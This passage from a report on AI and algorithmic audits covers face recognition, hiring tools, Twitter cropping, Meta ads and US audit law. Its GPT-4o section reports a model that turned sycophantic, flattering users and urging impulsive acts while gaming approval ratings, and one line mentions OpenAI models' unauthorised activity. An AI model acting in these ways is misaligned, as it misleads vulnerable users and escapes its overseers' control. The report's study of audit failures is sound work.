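| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies narrowed the gap by making fewer errors on darker-skinned women, rather than by getting worse at recognising men. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

This is good evidence that the audit led to changes. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced theirs. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less convincing, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Amazon might have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The companies might also have improved mainly on photographs like those in the test. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate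 of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

There is much less evidence that the audit reduced harm. It tested software that guesses a person's sex, but wrongful arrests happen when software matches a face to the wrong person. In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM tried to fix the original fault by building a more varied collection of faces, but it took the photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use of their pictures.

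### Two products that companies withdrew

Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm is a less clear case of a successful internal audit than its use as the standard example suggests. The account in Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, comes from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon knew that the tool did not treat men and women alike. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

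Amazon also dropped the tool because its models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. It would probably have dropped such a tool even if it had been fair. It is also uncertain how much harm the decision prevented. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. A harder test of an internal audit would be whether a company drops a biased product that works well and makes money.

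Twitter's first check of its image-cropping software missed a fault. The company began cropping photographs automatically in 2018, using software that predicted where people would look first and centred the preview there. It had tested the software for bias by putting two faces in one image and recording which one the software selected. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company did this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias.

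In September 2020, Twitter users began posting examples in which the image preview showed a white person and cut out a Black person. Twitter's researchers then ran a larger test. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the cropping software favoured white people over Black people by 4% compared with an even split, and women over men by 8%.

The first test may have missed the racial difference because it was too small. If the software chooses the white face 54% of the time, a test with 200 trials will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Twitter could have calculated this before launch and run more trials.

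The larger test did not support one of the users' complaints, that the software focused on women's bodies. It centred the crop away from the head in about three of every 100 pictures, for men and women alike, and then usually on something like the number on a sports shirt.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) traced some of the bias to the software's rule of always choosing the single point with the highest score, which meant a tiny difference between two faces could decide who appeared in the preview. Changing this rule might have reduced the bias, but the researchers recommended removing automatic cropping because even a perfectly balanced system would stop people from choosing how to present themselves. By May 2021, Twitter's phone apps were showing photographs of standard proportions in full.

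This case nearly passes the whole test, because removing the automatic cropping also ended any unfairness in how the software cropped pictures. But users were mainly responsible for the removal, which *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) attributes largely to the publicity their experiments received. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that AI audits have often followed journalism or public outcry. By then, the system has usually been affecting people for some time.

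### A repair with side effects

Few companies have published measurements from before and after an audit, even in the past two years. One of the best recent studies examines a change that Meta made under legal pressure. In 2022, Meta settled US Department of Justice allegations that its systems delivered housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. It then introduced its Variance Reduction System, which is meant to reduce differences in how often it shows these advertisements to different groups.

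*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination with real advertisements. The system reduced differences in ad delivery but increased what advertisers paid for each person reached, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

The settlement allowed this because it measured impressions, the number of times an advertisement appears on a screen. Showing the same advertisement to one woman ten times therefore counted as much as showing it once to each of ten women. The settlement also let Meta close a gap by reducing everyone's access. If an advertisement for a flat used to reach 600 men and 400 women and now reaches 350 of each, the gap is gone, but 50 fewer women see the advertisement. The researchers also designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost to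 advertisers, so the side effects were avoidable.

An auditor who checked only the measure in the settlement would have called the repair a success. The researchers had to measure something the settlement left out to find out whether people were better off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is one of the best-documented cases of a check that partly worked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery under control.

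As a result, the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

Before release, the company ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

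OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the problem, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would also do well on it.

Finally, expert testers talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

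According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the company's response. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but the company overruled the team.

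The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team called HH too sycophantic. If so, the testers had identified the fault and management chose to accept it, whereas if OpenAI's account is right, the testers had noticed a problem without knowing its cause. Either way, the people who were uneasy could not stop the release.

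The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

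OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early. These measures address the causes it identified, but OpenAI's explanation gives no figures for sycophancy before or after the rollback.

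If testers feel uneasy about every update, giving them a veto would block many good ones, so one bad outcome doesn't show that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. A company could learn how much weight testers' impressions deserve by recording them before each release and comparing them with what happens later.

### How audits fail

An audit can be accurate but test for the wrong thing. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. As Raji and colleagues point out, this did not address legal challenges over how the company had obtained its photographs. NIST made a similar mistake for years, regularly testing face recognition products without comparing their accuracy across demographic groups until after the Gender Shades study.

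An audit's scope can also be too vague. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tools for recruiting students and recent graduates. Critics said the audit was too general to support specific demands for change. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. They found that audits have more effect when auditors name a particular product and say what the company should do about it.

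Auditors sometimes examine a different system from the one people use. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that the social media company X, formerly Twitter, had published for its recommendation system. The release omitted the models that rank posts and the settings X uses in practice, so the audit could show that certain mechanisms existed in the code, but not which were active or how they affected what users saw. Internal auditors can have the same problem if they test a model before engineers add the final filters and instructions.

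Auditors who find a fault in the right system may still be unable to get it fixed. Internal auditors often struggle to persuade managers to act, as Birhane and colleagues note, and may face retaliation or censorship if they persist. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A finding can also get lost without anyone hiding it, as when OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised activity by its models weeks before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. A developer can reduce this risk by giving every serious finding an owner and a deadline and requiring a named executive to sign any decision to release the system without fixing it.

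A system, or the people and material around it, may also change after an audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier studies of how TikTok chooses videos for its users. The researchers created automated accounts that watched, liked or followed in different ways, then compared the videos each received. Watching a video had the greatest influence in the new tests, whereas one of the original studies, more than three years older, had found that following an account did.

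TikTok's software had probably changed in the meantime, but there were other possible explanations. Mosnar and colleagues found that the "follow" button did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary users, and that the company's records did not always show the automated accounts' likes and follows. Choosing a different measure could also reverse a conclusion. Repeating the work took one person about nine months, which helps explain why few researchers do it.

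Most audits are still one-off exercises, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) observes, even though the systems may change often and without notice. X's chief executive said in 2023 that its algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours. The 2025 study introduced a system that repeatedly gives models from OpenAI and DeepSeek the same kinds of material and records how their responses change. Regular tests can also show whether a fix lasts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, points out that a platform might comply only for a certain period or for certain users, which a single test could miss.

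### Failures that never happened

We can't judge from these cases how often audits work, because a successful audit may leave nothing for outsiders to see. If the hiring company fixes its tool before release, no applicant loses a job, no journalist investigates and the company has no obvious reason to announce that the tool was once biased. Most AI audits are internal, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes, so the public doesn't always hear about their successes. The best-known cases are therefore mostly public failures, and probably make audits look less effective than they are.

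Comparing companies that audit with companies that don't creates the opposite problem, because careful companies are more likely to audit. Suppose that audits make no difference, and that 5% of 40 careful companies and 20% of 60 careless ones have a serious failure each year.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit their systems | 30 | 10 | 3.5 | 8.75% |
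| Do not audit | 10 | 50 | 10.5 | 17.5% |

Companies that audit could fail half as often as those that don't even if their audits achieve nothing, because careful companies may be more likely to audit and less likely to fail. A researcher could try to correct for this by comparing companies of similar size with similar products, but carefulness is hard to measure.

Comparing one company before and after an audit can also be misleading. If a company commissions an audit after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even if the audit has no effect. A company that starts looking for faults will also find more of them, so its products may appear from its records to be getting worse.

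The most reliable way to test whether audits prevent failures is to assign different kinds of audit at random, as researchers did with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. A developer with many similar low-risk products could randomly choose half of them for a thorough audit, then compare complaints and errors a year later. Compulsory audits might also help because careless companies would have to take part, but only if companies obey the law, and few employers published audits under New York City's audit law.

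None of these methods would work well for the rarest and most severe dangers of general-purpose models. If one release in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe without an audit, and audits halved that risk, researchers would need nearly 50,000 audited releases, and as many unaudited ones, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For these dangers, developers can measure only whether the earlier steps work, such as finding and repairing faults. For example, they could plant known faults in a test version of a model and count how many the auditors find and how many of those the engineers repair.

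## Does an audit lower a developer's legal exposure or raise it?

An audit's effect on a developer's legal exposure, meaning the expected cost of lawsuits, fines and enforcement orders, depends largely on what the developer does with the findings. Fixing a fault gives people less reason to sue, but if the developer leaves it in place, the audit can help prove the case against the company. The effect also depends on the law, which several American states changed in 2025 and 2026.

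An applicant who thinks hiring software discriminated would normally sue the employer, but Derek Mobley sued Workday, the software company. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none, and he alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. The law firm Akin reports that the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

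In June 2026, the court also let claims under California's anti-discrimination law go ahead. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, an agent under that law is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. The judge accepted that the law could apply to applicants outside California, since Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. A developer in Workday's position therefore can't assume that only its customers face legal risk.

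### How an audit helps in court

The simplest benefit of an audit is that it can lead to repairs, and a repaired tool harms fewer people. In the earlier example, repairs made after the audit raised the hiring tool's impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.88 before any customer used it. Staying ignorant would not have protected the company, because an applicant bringing a disparate-impact claim doesn't have to show that anyone knew about the disparity.

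An audit can also be evidence of reasonable care, the standard in negligence cases. A company is negligent if it fails to take precautions that a sensible company would have taken, given how likely and serious the harm was. Common industry practice helps set that standard but doesn't settle it. In an American case from 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, a developer can't justify its failure to audit just by showing that its rivals don't audit either, and a developer that does audit can still lose if the audit was poor.

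In discrimination cases, an audit's records may matter more than its conclusion. If the dispute is over whether a less discriminatory alternative was available, a company that trained 60 models and kept the results can offer them as evidence. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that if they keep no records, a court or agency may infer an adverse impact from the missing data. The federal version of that rule is in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, whose standing is now in doubt.

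### Laws that reward testing

Some legislatures have tried to reward testing directly, using two main legal devices. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes something in the developer's favour, such as that the developer took reasonable care, unless the other side proves otherwise. An affirmative defence lets the developer escape liability even if the accusation is true, provided it proves a further fact, such as that it found and fixed the violation itself.

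Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a court hearing a case brought by the state attorney general would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had met the Act's other requirements. The Act also offered an affirmative defence to companies that discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and followed a recognised risk management framework, according to Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*.

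Neither reward is in the replacement law that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It requires developers to give their customers documents on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), complying with these requirements is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

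Testing could still save a developer money in Colorado. When someone sues over discrimination under state law, the court will divide the fault between developer and deployer. Suppose damages are $1 million and the court would otherwise assign 60% of the fault to the developer. If the developer can prove it found the problem with career gaps and told the employer not to use the tool on applicants who had them, the court might reduce the developer's share to 30%, saving it $300,000. The developer also has no liability under this provision for uses it didn't intend, advertise or agree to. Neither party can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, although both can buy insurance.

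Texas has the most generous defence as written. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework, but compliance alone doesn't excuse a violation. The defence doesn't expressly require the company to have fixed the violation, though a separate provision gives companies 60 days to do so before the state can sue.

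The Texas defence helps the hiring software company less than it seems to. The Act's ban on discrimination covers only systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate, and an unequal effect doesn't prove intent. A company that built a biased tool by accident probably hasn't violated the ban, so it wouldn't need the defence. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and its defences don't apply to an applicant's claim under federal law.

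Under California civil rights regulations in force since October 1, 2025, a court deciding whether an automated hiring tool discriminated can consider bias testing, or the lack of it, as evidence. The court can also consider the quality, scope, date and results of the testing, and how the company responded to the results. A recent, thorough test that led to a repair should therefore help the company, while a three-year-old test that showed a ratio of 0.75 and led to no changes could do it more harm than good.

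### California's SB 813: from a shield to a piece of evidence

California's legislature also considered a much bigger reward: protecting certified developers from some lawsuits. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 included this protection when it began in 2025, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

| Version | Who would examine AI systems | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill | Private organisations designated by the state attorney general | Certification is an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
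| June 2026 bill | AI auditors, using standards from a new state commission | No defence; failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself |
| Law signed in September 2026 | AI auditors, some of them designated by a state agency for their expertise | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |

The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 version as a "certification shield". If a certified chatbot had given a user dangerous medical advice that left them badly hurt, the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that it had the certificate, even if it had been careless. The hiring software company would have gained much less, because losing the chance of a job is neither a personal injury in the usual sense nor damage to property.

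Such a shield gives developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks, because they know in advance what they will get in return. But a lenient certificate protects them in court as well as a strict one does. The certifying organisations could have withdrawn certificates from systems that stopped complying, but people injured before the withdrawal might have had no claim.

By June 2026, the bill instead called for a commission to write one set of standards for complying with state law and a more demanding set for safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it was unclear whether these standards would be advisory or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The worry is reasonable, because once a state publishes a standard, an injured person's lawyer can ask why the developer didn't meet it.

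Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9. Section 8898.4 covers lawsuits alleging that an AI system caused harm. If an audit followed a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not require anyone to commission an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

Suppose a developer faces a $10 million injury claim that it has a 40% chance of losing, so its expected cost is $4 million, excluding legal fees. The 2025 shield would have removed nearly all of this. Under the enacted law, a good audit might persuade a jury that the developer was careful and reduce the chance of losing to 30%, which would save $1 million. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will bring such a claim, the expected saving when the developer commissions the audit is about $400,000 under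 the shield and $100,000 under the enacted law. The lightest audit proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost at least $300,000, so under the enacted law the developer would need other reasons to buy it.

Even that saving may overstate what the clause adds. A court applying ordinary negligence law could already have considered a competent audit, so the clause mainly prevents an argument over whether the audit is relevant. The clause also doesn't make an audit count in the developer's favour. A plaintiff could use the report to show that the company refused a repair the auditor recommended. Developers will also have to wait, because the state agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop its criteria for auditors.

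The weaker clause's one advantage over the shield is that a thorough audit should be worth more in court than a superficial one. When an audit is only evidence, the other side can attack a superficial one, and a jury can give it little weight. Under the shield, thoroughness would have mattered only if the certifying organisation insisted on it.

### How an audit can be used against the developer

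Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process known as discovery. An applicant's lawyers would want a document like the engineer's private note about career gaps. An early order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that the plaintiff was already asking for Workday's internal audit documents and the demographic data it had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that no such demographic data existed.

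Such documents can show that the company knew about a danger and did nothing. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests showed that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, but the company sold the car without fixing the problem. After hearing about the tests, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager who had suffered severe burns. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. Ford would have been in a better position if it had responded to the tests by moving or protecting the tank.

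Knowledge has a more limited effect in discrimination cases. Under Title VII, people who win a disparate-impact claim can get back pay and a court order, but punitive damages require intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held in a 1979 constitutional case that knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. An ignored audit could still help a plaintiff argue that the company kept using the tool because it was content with the result. Under the federal law against age discrimination, a wilful violation can double the back pay.

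Colorado's new law penalizes knowledge more directly. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Developers must also tell customers about "known risks". A developer that never tested for career gaps has no such risk to disclose, so the rule perversely rewards developers for not testing. The law's rule on updates avoids this problem by requiring developers to tell customers about changes that they know, or reasonably should know, are likely to affect the tool's results.

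A rough calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hiring tool has a serious fault, and that an audit before release would find 80% of such faults. If the company releases the tool with a fault it doesn't know about, it has a 20% chance of losing a $5 million case. If it releases the tool knowing about the fault, it has a 30% chance of losing a $10 million case.

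| What the company does | Expected legal cost |
|---|---|
| No audit | $300,000 |
| Audits and fixes every fault it finds | $60,000 |
| Audits and fixes nothing | $780,000 |

With these invented figures, the audit lowers the company's exposure only if the company fixes more than two thirds of the faults the audit finds. The threshold would be lower if knowing about a fault added less to the company's exposure. A company that expects its managers to ignore the auditors has a legal reason not to hire them, though that would leave its customers and their applicants worse off.

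Advertising an audit creates another risk, because consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with IntelliVision over claims that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The Commission alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims. A developer that advertises its hiring tool as "independently audited for bias" could face a similar complaint if the auditor checked only for sex discrimination, or checked a version that customers no longer use.

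### What lawyers can keep confidential

Companies often respond to these risks by putting a lawyer in charge of the audit. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can't make an existing spreadsheet privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler applied the privilege to Workday's bias tests. The plaintiffs had asked for the tests' data, code and results for Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares applicants' skills with a job's requirements. They argued that testing code is engineering work even when a lawyer is involved. But Workday showed that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was to get legal advice, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box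 Stays Partially Closed* explains that the judge distinguished raw applicant data from the lawyers' choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices could reveal the lawyers' thinking. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the decision on June 24.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because Workday had only mentioned outside the lawsuit that the tests existed and had not used them to defend itself in court. If it later does so, it will probably have to hand over the data.

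Workday can't easily use its test results to show a jury that its tools are fair while claiming privilege to stop the other side from checking them. This is a drawback under California's civil rights regulations, where the results and the company's response to them may be a valuable part of its defence. As more laws require or encourage testing, companies will also find it harder to claim that they tested to get legal advice, since testing will look like an ordinary business task. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that advises defendants, points out that a company can't run routine tests and label them privileged after someone complains.

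Limiting who can see an audit can also make it less useful for improving the product. Workday protected its tests from its opponents partly by limiting access to people who needed them to give legal advice. If that excludes the engineers who could repair a model, the lawyers can still tell them what to change, but may leave out details that would help them find the cause.

Companies have asked courts for a separate "self-critical analysis" privilege that would protect honest internal reviews even when no lawyer is involved. The idea dates to a 1970 case in which a federal court let a hospital keep the minutes of staff reviews confidential, on the grounds that doctors would otherwise be less candid. Most courts have refused to extend the privilege. In 1990, the Supreme Court refused to create a similar one for universities' confidential tenure reviews in a discrimination case. In 1992, the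 federal appeals court that covers California rejected the self-critical analysis privilege for routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway.

In 1996, Congress allowed lenders that test themselves for discrimination to keep the results confidential if they take appropriate action to correct any likely violation. This narrow protection covers tests that produce new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, but not analyses of existing loan files. If a similar rule applied to hiring software, it would protect the auditors' paired résumés but not their analysis of 1,800 past applications. Making confidentiality depend on correction is a sensible compromise, because a company that ignores the problems it finds loses the protection.

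### When the correction is the problem

People who benefited from a disparity may sue a company that fixes it. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. A group of firefighters who had passed, almost all of them white, sued.

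In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The city had discarded the results because of the successful candidates' race, which was disparate treatment (treating people differently because of race). It could justify this only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates were not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

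An audit can put a company in the same bind. Suppose an employer has already ranked its applicants when an auditor reports a ratio of 0.75. Women near the bottom may sue if the employer keeps the ranking, and men near the top may sue if it discards the ranking because too many men did well. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) raised the possibility that *Ricci* would make it legally risky to revise an algorithm after discovering that its results were discriminatory.

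In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim replied that the decision leaves companies free to audit their algorithms and change them for future applicants. The New Haven firefighters had studied for an exam and lost results they had already earned, but no applicant has a right to be ranked by a new model as the old one would have ranked them. The Supreme Court itself said that, before using a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. This is a strong argument for auditing before release, when there are no results to take away.

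The legal risk also depends on how the company fixes the disparity. Removing the career-gap feature changes the rule for everyone, while ranking men and women separately is illegal under the 1991 ban. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between men and women out of 60 equally accurate ones falls between these cases, because the engineers use sex to choose the model but the finished model doesn't use it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that is lawful. A thorough audit at least puts the company in a better position than New Haven, because a search for alternatives and a study of whether the tool predicts job performance provide the kinds of evidence the city lacked.

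### Where federal policy and the Workday case stand

Federal policy now makes inaction look safer than it is. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. The Commission had earlier opposed Workday's attempt to have Mobley's suit dismissed, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Commission can still act on complaints of intentional discrimination, so employers may now fear it more for how they correct a disparity than for leaving one alone.

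But the President's order did not change the statutes, and private lawsuits continue. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the Commission for closing an investigation into her claim that the company's delivery quotas disadvantaged women. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because Cross had no standing to challenge the agency's choices, but suggested she could sue Amazon directly. Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, advise companies to keep auditing for this reason.

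More than 15,000 people have joined a private age discrimination claim against Workday since May 2025, when the court gave preliminary approval for them to join as a group. Workday argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all. Two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagreed and in July 2026 refused to let the company appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. A developer's exposure to such claims may therefore depend on where the applicant sues.

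On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says the classes could include millions of applicants, that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the expert's data did not include applicants' ages.

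The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone, so the case so far shows more about who can sue and what evidence they can see than about whether Workday's testing worked. That testing may never come before a jury. However, Beeler ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff and the reports could show whether it knew about possible disparities. A company that keeps its audit confidential can still have to produce other evidence of what it knew.

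### How a developer can keep the benefit

The most useful precaution is to decide before the audit who will act on its findings and with what budget. For each serious finding, the company should record the evidence, the decision and who made it, the change to the system, and the result of the retest. It should also record why it left any fault unfixed and what it told customers.

Repairs also carry less legal risk than companies sometimes fear. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. The rule doesn't necessarily cover the investigation that led to the repair, so staff should write reports assuming a court may read them. A finding such as "the impact ratio was 0.75 on 1,800 applications" is more useful to engineers than "this tool is illegal", and less damaging if the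 writer has misunderstood the law.

Houston Harbaugh recommends separating tests done to get legal advice from tests done for compliance. A lawyer could direct a confidential investigation of a suspected violation, while the company's ordinary release tests produce results it is willing to show customers, regulators and a jury. The release tests must give an accurate picture without the confidential results, because a company that sends every bad result to its lawyers and publishes the good ones risks misleading its customers. Any public claim should state which version and groups the auditors examined, and when.

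The developer and its customers also need to agree on who keeps the data. Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, largely because Workday's contracts left the customers in control of it. That protected Workday from one demand, but a developer without such data can't easily check how its tool works in practice or prove that a repair helped. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to their applicant data and to the results of any bias tests. The hiring software company could ask for a similar right to monthly selection rates from its customers, along with a duty to investigate when those rates fall below the agreed limit.

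## Why do developers audit voluntarily, and why do they hold back?

A developer that isn't legally required to audit will usually do so only if it expects the audit to save more than it costs. Suppose the hiring software company is about to release a new product, and its managers make these estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the product has a serious fault | 10% |
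| d | Chance that an audit finds the fault | 80% |
| q | Chance that the fault comes to light if nobody fixes it | 50% |
| L | The company's loss if it does | $20 million |
| r | Cost of repairing the fault | $2 million |
| c | Cost of the audit | $300,000 |

An unfixed fault has an expected cost of qL, or $10 million. Repairing it costs $2 million, so the company saves $8 million by finding it. But there may be no fault, or the audit may miss it. The audit is therefore worth buying when

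p × d × (qL − r) > c

The left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × $8 million, or $640,000. After paying for the audit, the company can expect to gain $340,000.

The cost of an audit is the easiest of these figures to estimate. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, summarises what companies and campaigners told the government. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

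The chance of a fault is much harder to estimate, and optimistic managers will buy too few audits. If they put the chance at 4%, the left side of the formula falls to $256,000 and they skip the audit. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour in AI products. One interviewee described engineers who were "pretty confident" about their model and "just making assumptions" about how people used it.

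### When other people bear the loss

The calculation so far assumes that the company bears the whole $20 million of harm. With hiring software, much of the harm falls on rejected applicants. If the company bears only $6 million, leaving the fault alone has an expected cost to the company of $3 million, so repairing it saves $1 million. The left side of the formula falls to $80,000, and the company loses $220,000 by auditing.

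The company will skip this audit, even though it and the applicants together would still gain $340,000 from it. With these figures, the audit pays for the company only if it has to bear at least $11.5 million of the $20 million. A start-up with assets of $5 million can't lose that much, however badly its product performs. The figures also understate the case for the audit, because people can miss out on jobs through a fault that is never discovered.

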